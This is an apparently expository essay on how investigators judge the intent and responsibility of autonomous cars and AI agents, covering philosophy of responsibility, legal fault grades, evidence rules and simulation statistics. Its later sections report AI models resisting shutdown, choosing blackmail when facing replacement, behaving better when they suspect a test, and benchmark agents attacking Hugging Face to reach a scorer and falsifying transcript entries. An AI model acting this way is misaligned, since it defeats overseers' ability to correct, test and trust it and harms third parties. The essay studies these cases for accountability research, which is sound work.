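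Another reply uses a weaker sense of "could". Someone stranded in the wilderness without a car can still drive, in the sense that they have the skill. Black leaves Jones's skills intact, so if responsibility requires only a general ability to do otherwise, Jones has it. To find out whether a program has the general ability to avoid pedestrians, an investigator would run it where the brakes work and the road is dry. On this reading, applying the principle requires an answer to the other-situations question, not the alternatives question as it first seemed. But the reading is hard to apply to the hunter, which brakes for walls and never for people. It has everything it needs to brake for a person except a rule that would make it do so, and "general ability" is too vague to settle whether the hunter has the ability without that rule.

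Defenders also allow responsibility to trace back to an earlier choice. A man who turns violent when drunk may be unable to stop himself from throwing a punch, but he could have chosen not to drink. For a car, the earlier choice might be its speed on the approach to the ice. Further back, though, the choices are no longer the program's, because engineers picked the rewards, the training data and the tests. Tracing therefore leads to the program's controller, rather than to an earlier state of the same agent as it does with the drunk man. This is a good reason to use tracing in accountability, since the controller is the one who has to answer for the program.

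Even some philosophers who think that responsibility is compatible with determinism reject Frankfurt's argument for that view. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends compatibilism but argues that anyone persuaded by Frankfurt's stories has fallen for a bad argument.

### Whether the case assumes determinism

The most influential objection to Frankfurt is a dilemma about the twitch that Black relies on to predict Jones's decision. If the twitch guarantees what Jones will decide, then something earlier determined his decision, and anyone who thinks that determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the twitch doesn't guarantee the decision, then Jones could still decide the other way after Black has relaxed, so he has an alternative. Either way, Jones is not both clearly responsible and clearly without alternatives.

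Frankfurt's supporters have answers to both halves. They can grant, for the sake of argument, that Jones isn't responsible if his choice is determined, but deny that Black is the reason. Black does nothing, so Jones is exactly as responsible with him as without him. They can also design cases without a reliable sign. Derk Pereboom imagines a man who is deciding whether to cheat on his taxes and who could only change his mind if a strong moral reason occurred to him. A device would make him cheat if one did. No such reason occurs to him, though one could have at any moment, and he cheats. Critics argue that these newer cases either reintroduce determinism or leave an alternative open, and the debate continues.

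With a deterministic program, the first half of the dilemma is simply true. The program's code and inputs fix its command, and a saboteur's device wouldn't need a twitch, because it could run a copy of the program and see what comes out. Someone who thinks that determinism excludes responsibility should conclude that no such program is ever responsible for anything, on ice or on a dry road. A program that randomises is closer to the second half. If it draws a fresh random number after the device has checked, it may brake after all. (Most software uses pseudo-random numbers, which a device with the same starting value could predict.)

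None of this threatens the finding that an investigator wants. In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), Fischer accepts that Frankfurt has separated responsibility from control but denies that this shows responsibility to be consistent with determinism. The same separation applies to cars. The idle device should not change how anyone judges the program, whatever they believe about determinism, and an investigator can confirm this by running the program without the device. The dispute about determinism concerns whether the program itself deserves blame, which does not affect the controller's responsibility for choosing it.

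The idea of Jones's own reasons carries over less well to programs. Frankfurt's argument is persuasive partly because Jones wants to do what he does. On the functional view of intention, the fit between a program's behaviour and a purpose has to take the place of wanting. The argument therefore supports treating the hunter's aim as real evidence about the hunter, but leaves open whether the hunter is someone who can be blamed.

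### Responding to reasons

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza offer an account of what responsibility requires if it doesn't require alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it with a driving lesson. Sally steers right in a car with dual controls. Her instructor is happy with this, but would have turned the car right if she had tried to go anywhere else. Sally lacks what Fischer and Ravizza call regulative control, because she could not have made the car go left, but she has guidance control, because her own steering took it right.

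Guidance control requires that the mechanism that produced the act be responsive to reasons. There must be some situation with good reason to act differently in which the same mechanism would have recognised that reason and acted on it. Sally does not need to be able to reach that situation herself. She meets the requirement because she would have turned left if there had been a cyclist on the right and no instructor.

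This is an other-situations question, similar to the "might" questions that Judson and colleagues put to their solver. Fischer and Ravizza's account also explains why an investigator should leave the saboteur's device out of the scenarios. If the device had intervened, a different mechanism would have produced the act, and the investigator is asking about the one that actually did.

Of the three cars at the junction, the reasonable car responds to a good reason, the other car's turn signal. The pathological car also changes its behaviour with the circumstances, but in the wrong way, using the same facts that a careful car uses to avoid people. Guidance control therefore shows that an act belongs to the mechanism, but deciding whether the act was malicious takes a separate judgement.

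The account's treatment of excuses fails for a controller. A person whose behaviour no reason could change, such as someone with a severe compulsion, normally has an excuse. If the impatient car would enter the junction no matter what was in the way, it lacks guidance control, and by analogy it has an excuse too. But a company that sells a car which ignores every reason to stop has more to answer for than one whose car usually stops.

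### The question each grade of fault turns on

The Model Penal Code's grades don't all depend on the same question:

| Grade | What the investigator has to show | Where the answer mostly comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The agent was aiming at a collision | The other-situations question |
| Knowledge | A collision was practically certain, and the agent's own estimates reflected this | The agent's beliefs, with a forecast for its policy |
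| Recklessness | The agent's estimates included a serious risk, and it had a much safer course at a reasonable cost | The alternatives question, with the agent's beliefs |
| Negligence | A reasonable policy would have detected the risk and reduced it | The alternatives question |
| Accident | No reasonable policy would have done much better | The alternatives question |

Much of the disagreement over the mixed cases comes from differences in the kind of fault alleged. Showing that the harm was unavoidable is a good defense against a charge of negligence, because a careful driver would have done no better from the same starting point. It is also a defense against most charges of recklessness, unless the agent was reckless in getting into that position. It is not a defense against a charge that the agent meant to cause the harm, since people can aim at things that would have happened anyway.

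A car halfway through a skid may predict its own collision with near certainty. If nothing can prevent the collision, that prediction does not put the car at fault, just as it would not put a passenger at fault. Fault depends on what the car estimated when it last had a useful choice, so an investigator has to consider its beliefs at each moment together with its agency at that moment.

In these tests, what an agent "could" have done doesn't depend on its own particular limits, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man so emotionally disturbed that a mild provocation compels him to kill. Under criminal law, he is guilty of murder instead of manslaughter because a reasonable person would have ignored the provocation. A moral judgement might be more lenient because he was unable to resist. The legal approach supports comparing a car's program with a set of reasonable policies,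 even though a deterministic program could never have departed from its own policy.

### An aim that made no difference

Liability for a harm generally requires causation as well as fault. Carro and Lagnado (2026) explain in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* that the defendant must be the factual or "but-for" cause of the injury, meaning that the injury would not have happened without the defendant. The hunter's command on the ice fails this test, because the car would have hit the pedestrian anyway.

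In criminal law, someone who fires at an empty bed, believing that their enemy is asleep in it, has committed attempted murder although nobody was in danger. Under the Model Penal Code, courts judge an attempt by the circumstances as the defendant believed them to be, and require both a purpose and a substantial step towards carrying it out. The case of the hunter on ice looks like an attempt that happened to coincide with the intended harm.

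Suppose the program classified the road as dry and estimated the collision risk at 0.1 if it braked and 0.9 if it accelerated, but the real risk on the ice was 0.95 either way. Real agency is 0, so an investigator can't infer anything about purpose from the collision. In the world as the program represented it, agency is 0.8 and the quotient is 1. That is evidence of an attempt, though a fault can also produce one high quotient, as it did with the low sun. Tests in other situations would help rule out a fault.

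The requirement of a substantial step also limits what the tests can prove. Suppose the hunter had detected the ice, calculated that no command would change the outcome, and coasted. It would still hunt people on dry roads, but it took no step towards hitting anyone in this crash. Similarly, a human driver who skids on the way to a victim's house to kill them has not attempted murder by skidding. To find an attempt, an investigator needs both an aim that the tests support and a command in this run that served that aim.

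In the case of the car with the idle device, the program's command did drive the car into the pedestrian, but the simple but-for test fails here too, because the device would have caused the collision if the program had braked. It would be absurd to treat the program's conduct as a mere attempt because of a backup that never operated. It is more sensible to follow the commands through the log to find what produced this collision before asking what would otherwise have caused it.

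The program made the attempt only in the functional sense. A controller attempts a crime if the controller had the purpose, and the hunter's behaviour alone doesn't establish that. In a civil claim for this pedestrian's injuries, the controller has a strong defence on causation if the analysis starts with the car already on the ice, but a much weaker one if the car drove onto the ice too fast. The defence also doesn't show that the rest of the fleet should stay on the road.

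### Other runs as evidence

Courts have long been wary of inferring what someone did on one occasion from how they generally behave. The Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 404. Character Evidence; Crimes or Other Acts* (2015) bars this inference in US federal courts, with some exceptions. A prosecutor can't use a defendant's past assaults to show that he is violent and therefore probably threw this punch. But the same assaults may be admissible for another purpose, such as proving intent, knowledge or a plan, or ruling out a mistake or accident.

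The rule's wording probably doesn't cover a car's test runs, because it refers to the character of a "person" and a simulated collision is an experiment rather than a past act. But the reasons for the rule may still apply. The notes to the rule quote a California law commission, which reasoned that character evidence has slight probative value, can be very prejudicial, and distracts from what actually happened.

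Low probative value is much less of a problem for tests of a fixed program than for evidence of a person's character. An honest person may steal when desperate, but the same version of a deterministic program always gives the same command when its inputs and memory are the same. That certainty doesn't extend to different inputs, even similar ones. A program can brake for a pedestrian at 12 metres and accelerate at 11, which would be very strange in a person. So tests are strong evidence about the situations they cover, but sometimes weaker than character evidence about untested situations between them. The controller may also have updated the software since the crash, in which case tests of the current version are tests of a different program.

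An investigator also rarely needs the inference that the rule forbids, from a car's tendency to accelerate to the conclusion that it accelerated this time, because the log normally shows what the car did. The investigator still has to establish why it accelerated, and the rule permits evidence of other behavior to show intent or absence of mistake. Suppose a random glitch would make an ordinary car accelerate at a pedestrian one time in ten. If the car does so in five out of five independent tests, the chance that glitches alone would cause all five is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. This argument applies only to random faults. A systematic fault, such as the one in low sun, would appear in all five tests if they shared the same light, so the tests have to vary the conditions that might cause it.

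The danger of prejudice remains. The commission worried that character evidence lets a jury punish a bad man "despite what the evidence in the case shows actually happened". The averaging in the pedestrian-crossing study carries this risk, because twenty generated scenarios would have produced a verdict of intention even if the car had driven perfectly in the original crash. Twenty animations of a car running people down could also prejudice jurors. A judge could reduce the risk by admitting the scenarios only as evidence of purpose, and only after other evidence shows that the car's commands contributed to this collision. In criminal cases, the rule also requires prosecutors to notify the defendant of evidence about other acts. Notice of the scenarios would be just as useful, because the controller could then run scenarios of its own.

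The objection may not apply at all to a claim against the controller. According to the notes, the rule doesn't apply where character is itself part of the claim, as in an action for "negligently entrusting a motor vehicle to an incompetent driver". In such a case, the victim has to prove that the driver was generally incompetent. A company that puts a badly tested program in charge of a car has done something very similar. The program's behavior in other situations would then be direct evidence of the controller's fault, although the victim would still have to show that this fault caused the crash.

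### How people assign responsibility

Jurors and the public may not reason in any of these ways. Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg tested whether people hold someone more responsible for a failure when a different decision would have prevented it (*Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, 2024).

Fifty online participants saw a series of simulated commutes on a grid. In each one, a woman called Jane and an AI share a car and have to reach her workplace on time. Jane knows which roads are closed, the AI knows which traffic spots are congested, and neither knows about accidents until the car is close to them. At some point the AI asks Jane who should drive the rest of the way. They arrive late in all 16 commutes, and the participants rated Jane's and the AI's responsibility separately from 0 to 100.

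The commutes came in eight pairs. Participants saw the same events in both versions of a pair, but a traffic spot on the road not taken was congested in one version and clear in the other. Jane's other choice would have meant arriving on time only if that spot was clear. This design isolates the effect of avoidability in hindsight.

Avoidability made a small difference. Participants rated Jane 6.5 points more responsible on average when the other choice would have worked, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 13.8, so the true effect could be zero. They also held her more responsible when her choice was wrong given what she knew, but rated the AI the same either way.

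Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled Jane's ratings with the formula

$$r = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 E + \alpha_3 C + \alpha_4 E C,$$

where $E$ is how expected the other choice was, given her beliefs, and $C$ is the probability that it would have succeeded. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.83, compared with 0.38 for a model that used only how long Jane had been driving. But most of this success seems to come from $E$. In a test of how well six models predicted held-out ratings, the model with $E$ alone did nearly as well as the full one, and the model with $C$ alone came last. People seem to care more about whether Jane should have chosen differently than about whether it would have helped.

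Ratings of the AI followed a simpler pattern. The time the AI had spent driving predicted them with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.64 for the researchers' full model, though the ratings varied little between commutes. Participants also differed widely, with driving time the best predictor for 21 of the 50 and the full model the best for only 3. Because the average doesn't describe a typical participant, it is a weak basis for claims about how people in general judge.

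The experiment is only indirectly relevant to the hunter. Being late for work is a mild harm, and neither Jane nor the AI wanted it. Participants also learned nothing about how either would behave on other days, so the study tests only the alternatives question, not the other-situations question. No replication seems to have appeared.

The experiments by Carro and Lagnado add the missing element of a harmful aim, though they are not a replication. Their participants read about an AI that hacks bank accounts after a user asks it to generate money. About 160 people each read one of three versions, in which the user ordered the hacking, set only the goal of making money, or did neither and the AI hacked the banks to gain power.

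| Who chose what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both | 73 | 49 |

When the user ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses about equally likely without the user as without the AI, yet they blamed the user far more. So people can blame two agents differently even when they think the outcome would have been about as likely without either one. Participants put more blame on whoever had chosen the harmful course, which suggests that many people would blame a hunter for what it was trying to do, even on ice. The stories stated who had chosen what, but an investigator would first have to establish that.

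Participants also held people and machines to different standards. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human carried it out, participants rated the human as more of a cause than the AI, even for the same action. When the researchers added the AI's developer to the story, participants rated the developer as a major cause and lowered their ratings of the user, but not of the AI. Unlike the Shapley value, these lay judgements don't divide a fixed amount of responsibility, so a jury could find fault with a hunter's controller without blaming the hunter any less.

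## Whether simulation can answer either question reliably

When nobody can prove from an agent's code what it would have done, an investigator can run the agent repeatedly and count the outcomes. This method works on neural networks and on agents that choose partly at random, and it can address both the alternatives question and the other-situations question.

### What a re-run needs

The simulation has to use the version of the agent that was running at the time. For a car, that means the same software release, maps and settings. For an agent built on a language model, it means the same model weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), standing instructions, tools and settings that control how randomly it picks words. Companies often update and retire models, and testing a later model shows only how that model behaves.

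The investigator also has to restore the state at the moment the re-run begins. A car's log may record every position and speed but not the program's memory of where it last detected a pedestrian. Without that memory, the re-run starts from a different state, even though the positions and speeds match.

The simulation also needs a model of everyone else, because the log doesn't show how they would have responded if the system had acted differently. Judson and colleagues avoid this problem by holding the surroundings fixed, but an investigator can't do that when asking whether the pedestrian would have lived. The alternatives question is usually about harm, so it tends to depend more heavily on a model of the surroundings.

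### How many runs are enough

Suppose the agent causes a collision in a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ independent runs, and the true probability in the simulator is $p$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the estimate is off by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat{p} - p| \geq \varepsilon\big) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting both $\varepsilon$ and the right-hand side to 0.05 gives 95% confidence that the error is below 5 percentage points. Then $n = \ln 40 / (2 \times 0.05^2) = 737.8$, so 738 runs are enough, whatever the true probability is. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

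A series of simulated runs without harm is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If an agent does something harmful in 3% of runs, it still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without doing it, because $0.97^{100} = 0.048$. So 100 harmless runs are consistent with a rate near 3%, which would be far too high for a car that passes thousands of pedestrians. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 harmless runs.

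Sampling error also distorts the intention quotient most where agency is low. In the earlier example of the car that brakes too late, agency was 0.82 on the dry road and 0.10 on the ice. If the estimate of the car's own collision risk is 0.05 too high, its quotient rises by 0.06 on the dry road but by 0.5 on the ice. To estimate the quotient on the ice to within 0.05, an investigator would need about 74,000 runs, even with the two extremes known exactly. When comparing two policies, it helps to expose both to the same random events in each pair of runs, such as the same patches of ice and the same pedestrian movements, because most of the noise then cancels out.

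This arithmetic does not account for errors in the simulator. If the simulated road has too much grip, the estimate will be wrong, and increasing the sample from 738 runs to 738,000 will only make it look more certain.

### Reconstructed crashes and the attentive driver

The best-known re-runs of real crashes come from Waymo's own researchers. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, then simulated them with Waymo's driving program in place of one of the human drivers. The program replaced the driver who had started the conflict in 52 simulations, and a driver who had to respond to someone else in 39.

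| Role | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three crashes that didn't change, another vehicle hit the simulated car from behind.

The perfect score in the first row is weak evidence of skill, because many fatal crashes start with someone speeding or running a red light, and a program that does neither avoids the conflict without needing any skill. The second row is the better test, but the choice of crashes favours the program there too. Human driving ended in a death in every case in the set. The set contains no near misses that a human driver handled well and the program might have handled badly, so the study has almost no way to show the program doing worse than the humans.

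It is also too easy for the program to outperform the driver who crashed, since that driver may have been drunk or looking at a phone. In a 2022 paper, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver Behavior Reference Model in Reconstructed Fatal Collisions*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues therefore added a reference driver, a mathematical model of a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. In the responding role, the reference driver prevented 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's program prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

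The gap in crashes prevented is an eighth of the set. Since the earlier study had only 39 responding cases, that is probably four crashes at most. The gap is a reasonable sign that the program responds at least as well as an attentive person, but it does not show precisely how much better the program is.

For the alternatives question, the reference driver is a single admissible policy that the investigator has chosen as fair. This makes the comparison easy to explain to a jury. But the model describes only how an attentive person reacts once a conflict has begun, and leaves out how a cautious person drives beforehand. Waymo's comparison for the Santa Monica crash has the same limitation.

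Reference drivers need testing against real ones. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) compared two reference driver models from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping with human drivers in recorded conflicts where another vehicle cut in. They questioned whether the models were as competent and careful as the regulation assumes. Their work doesn't cover Waymo's model, but it shows that a reference driver can seem sensible and still differ from the people it represents.

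Insurance claims offer a partial check on the simulations because they don't depend on anyone's simulator. Researchers from the insurer Swiss Re and, again, from Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers (Di Lillo et al., 2024). They found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for the driverless cars. This supports the general finding that the program crashes less, but it doesn't show whether the program, or anyone else, would have avoided a particular crash.

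### Replacing one step in an agent's run

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads its instructions and everything that has happened so far, chooses an action such as searching the web or editing a file, reads the result, and chooses again. The log is mostly text, so an investigator can replace a step and let the agent continue from there.

Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, survey methods of this kind. They define the contribution of a step $e_i$ to a run $\tau$ as

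$$\Delta U(e_i) = U(\tau) - U(\tau[e_i \to \varnothing]),$$

where $U$ measures how well the run turned out and $\varnothing$ stands for deleting the step or putting something neutral in its place. Some methods put in a feasible alternative instead and check whether a failure turns into a success. For several agents working together, one method fixes everything up to a chosen message, samples other messages that the agent could have sent, and follows each to its end.

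The formula compares one recorded run with one altered run, which is risky when the agent behaves randomly, because the outcome might have differed anyway. Investigators also need to re-run the agent with nothing changed, just as a drug trial needs a placebo group. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong files, and it avoids the mistake in 60 of 100 re-runs after the investigator changes step 12. If it also avoids the mistake in 35 of 100 re-runs with step 12 left alone, the change accounts for only 25 of those 60 percentage points.

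*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies step replacement to failed runs by teams of language-model agents. A language model reads the log and suggests where the run went wrong. The system then edits a message or a plan at that point and reruns the rest. On tasks from two benchmarks of web research and general assistance, the edits turned 18–28% of failures into successes. The reruns confirmed or refuted 30–60% of the suggested explanations and left the rest unresolved.

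Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each repair the same run. An investigator who stops at the first successful edit will report that step as *the* cause, but another who starts elsewhere could blame a different step, perhaps one taken by a different agent with a different controller. It would be better to try edits throughout the run and report all the ones that work.

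Restoring the state is the harder problem. As Liu and Li point out, a text log doesn't capture hidden state, undo irreversible operations, or return an outside service to its earlier condition. If an agent emptied a customer database at step 9, a replay from step 8 needs the database as it was before. If the agent read a web page that has since changed, the replay needs the old page. Investigators can't recover these things afterwards, so the controller has to save snapshots and random seeds (the starting values for the program's random numbers) while the agent is working. A regulator that wanted reliable replays could require this of agents with dangerous permissions, much as aviation authorities require flight recorders.

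### Changing the instructions

The simplest thing to change in the other-situations question is the instructions. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studies an agent that sets up a mobile phone base station. An operator types a request, a language model turns it into settings, the network runs, and the model reports the result. The operator then asks what would have happened with a different request under the same conditions.

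Farzaneh and colleagues use Pearl's procedure of abduction, action and prediction, and one part of it is unusually reliable here. The language model picks each word by the Gumbel-max contest described earlier. Oberst and Sontag had to assume that chance worked this way for patients, but the language model is programmed to work this way, so the random numbers are on record and the investigator can reuse them. The logs don't uniquely identify the random factors that affected the network, so Farzaneh and colleagues train a neural network to infer them from the observed run, using a simplified simulator that leaves out details such as rapid changes in signal strength.

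In 100 test cases, they compared this replay with two cruder methods that ignore the original run. The table gives the average error in the predicted network speed and delay.

| Method | Error in speed | Error in delay |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with inferred conditions, simplified simulator | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Fresh run on the full network | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Fresh run, simplified simulator | 0.33 | 0.60 |

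The replay in a rough simulator did better than a fresh run on the full network, because chance events turn out differently in a fresh run. For a question about one event, recovering the conditions of that event can matter more than realism.

The "full network" was itself a more detailed simulator, so Farzaneh and colleagues could find the right answers by running it again with the same random seed. The experiment can therefore measure the error caused by simplifications the researchers chose, but not by factors nobody thought to model. After a real accident, investigators can't rerun events with the same seed to check an answer.

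They also offer a version that produces a set of possible reports, calibrated so that at least one is close to the truth with a chosen probability. This shows the uncertainty better than a single guess does. But such guarantees hold on average over cases like those used for calibration, and an accident is likely to differ from most of them.

### The shutdown dispute

A 2025 dispute shows how much a result can depend on which words an investigator changes. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, gave language models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a notice warned that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's model o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

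That difference is too large for sampling error to explain. With 95% confidence, the true rates lie between about 70% and 87% without the instruction, and between about 3% and 14% with it. Readers disagreed about what the remaining resistance meant, and some took it as a sign that the model was protecting itself.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a more mundane explanation for the model's resistance to shutdown. The model had been told to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop it from finishing them, but not which instruction mattered more. When the researchers added that allowing the shutdown took priority, even over unfinished problems, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested.

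Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish replied for Palisade in *Shutdown resistance in large language models* (2025), whose later version covers more than 100,000 runs with thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with shutdown even when explicitly instructed not to. The highest rate for any model was 97% of runs. The rates depended on how clearly the instruction was worded, where it appeared, and whether the prompt suggested that the model's survival was at stake. Models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which developers use for standing instructions, even though models are supposed to give that prompt more weight.

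Ambiguity therefore explains the first o3 results well but the later ones poorly. The later results don't establish self-preservation either, because a model that pursues only its task would also resist a shutdown that interrupts it. Ward and colleagues' test for intention suggests how to distinguish self-preservation from task completion. Researchers could guarantee that the task will get done, for instance by telling the model that another system will finish the problems, and see whether it still resists shutdown. They could then test the reverse case, with a notice that threatens completion of the remaining problems but leaves the model running.

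Even this would leave some doubt. A prompt about a machine facing permanent shutdown resembles much science fiction, and a model trained on those stories might simply continue the story. Wording meant to raise the stakes also changes the kind of text the model is responding to. The best protection against this is to vary the wording in many ways while keeping the stakes the same, and to rely only on differences in the model's behavior that persist across those variations.

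### Systems that recognise a test

An agent may also behave well because it has worked out that it is in a test. This is worse than ordinary sampling error, since more runs don't help. Suppose the agent recognises a share $r$ of the tests, and causes harm at rate $a$ when it recognises one and at rate $b$ otherwise. The investigator measures

$$ra + (1-r)b,$$

while the rate that matters outside the laboratory is close to $b$.

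Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) suggests how widely a model's rate of misconduct can differ between scenarios it calls real and those it calls tests. The researchers gave models control of a fictional company's email, which included news that the company was about to replace them and material they could use for blackmail. One model, Claude Opus 4, chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. If an agent with those two rates recognised nine tests in ten and took the rest for real, an investigator would measure a blackmail rate of about 11%.

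The researchers didn't control what the model believed, though, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment. The model may have been more likely to write "this is a test" in runs where it was already inclined to behave well. A better design would randomly add or remove clues that the scenario is a test, such as implausible names or a conveniently timed secret, and keep everything else the same.

OpenAI has tried to remove the clues by starting from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, its researchers take past conversations with an older model, strip out identifying details, have a new model write the next response, and count how often each kind of misbehaviour appears. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that they used about 1.3 million conversations and four models from the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4,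 they fixed their predictions before looking at any data from its release.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on deliberately difficult prompts. It was also more accurate than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one in 8 of 11 categories, which is encouraging, though 11 categories is a small sample. The models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in the replayed conversations as in real use, and much more often in traditional tests. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* concludes that the models don't seem able to tell replayed conversations from real ones.

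As published, this method keeps the situation and swaps the model, so it has the form of the alternatives question. An investigator could use the same conversations for the other question by running the model under investigation through thousands of real situations it never faced. This would work well for finding out how the model usually behaves. It would be less useful for finding out what the model is aiming at, because the situations that reveal this are often strange, like a junction where waiting makes sense only as bait. The more an investigator alters a recorded situation to make it revealing, the more likely the model is to notice the alteration.

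Rare behaviour is also hard to catch by replaying conversations. OpenAI recommends traditional tests for severe but rare risks. If an agent does something terrible once in ten million conversations, a replay of 1.3 million will probably contain no examples. In Anthropic's (2026) summer tests of agents, researchers instead search for bad behaviour under controlled conditions. Such a search can show that an agent *might* do something, but its success rate doesn't estimate how often the agent does it in ordinary use.

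### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, when about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' conduct. The three spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in August.

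Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Stealing the answers seems to have been a less important motive. Flaws in the benchmark made many of the agents' tasks impossible to complete as intended, and these agents were looking for another way to get a passing score.

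The evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning that the models wrote before acting, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The investigators had a language model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Reason expressed (agents could have several) | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
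| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all of them mentioned both the scorer and solutions, so the counts barely separate the two motives. When the model had to pick a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and they think the two motives are often hard to tell apart.

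The sequence of events is stronger evidence. The agents had already worked out the answers their tasks required before the attack, but they went on because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. This was, by accident, close to the test that Ward and colleagues propose. The answers were guaranteed and the agents attacked anyway, so getting the answers can't have been the whole reason. One of the main coordinating agents also seemed to lose interest once the attack failed to find a system it was looking for. That fits an instrumental motive, but the agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

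The agents' written reasoning is also evidence of what they knew. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. At least one agent decided not to take part, so an agent in roughly that position could refuse, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active at the time joined the attack.

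Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent runs, but these agents were reading each other's messages and taking assignments from each other, so the 90% does not estimate how often such an agent would join an attack on its own. For this purpose, 533 agents that persuade each other are closer to one run than to 533 independent runs. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had in some cases included collaboration with other agents, which might explain why they followed requests so readily. Checking this was outside the inquiry's terms.

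The records also had gaps. The investigators first received about 285 transcripts, most of them picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. These covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, while the final set covered a bit more than 90%. Individual actions had no recorded times, so the investigators estimated them. The estimates were usually accurate to within seconds, but the worst test case was off by about nine hours. Agents had falsified some entries in at least 96 transcripts, although the cases the investigators found were small and obvious.

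Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, because no human team could have read that much text in six days. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on the same model. The researchers found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable. They didn't notice it misleading them, but they couldn't rule it out.

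The inquiry barely addresses what the agents would have done in other situations. Its agreed scope excluded whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in different circumstances. The investigators couldn't have tested the last point anyway, because about 95% of the agents were running on an internal research model that OpenAI had withdrawn after the attack and that the investigators could not query.

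In the missing runs, an investigator could give the same model tasks that are possible, tell it truthfully how the scorer works, or have it work alone. If it stopped looking for ways into other companies' systems once it knew that nobody would check how it got the answers, that would support the conclusion about the scorer. If it carried on, the agents' stated reasons would be much harder to believe. Running the model alone would show how much of the conduct came from the model and how much from the group.

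OpenAI's account points to training as a cause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when their normal tools were missing or broken, and that some received rewards after doing so. This would make similar conduct likely in other situations where agents get stuck. But Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out and had no mandate to confirm its claims.

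The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a fuller inquiry that METR had already proposed. Outside researchers could run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and search the training data for earlier examples. METR expects that this could take weeks or months. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the research model, which suggests that a copy still exists and could be run for such an inquiry if OpenAI allowed it.
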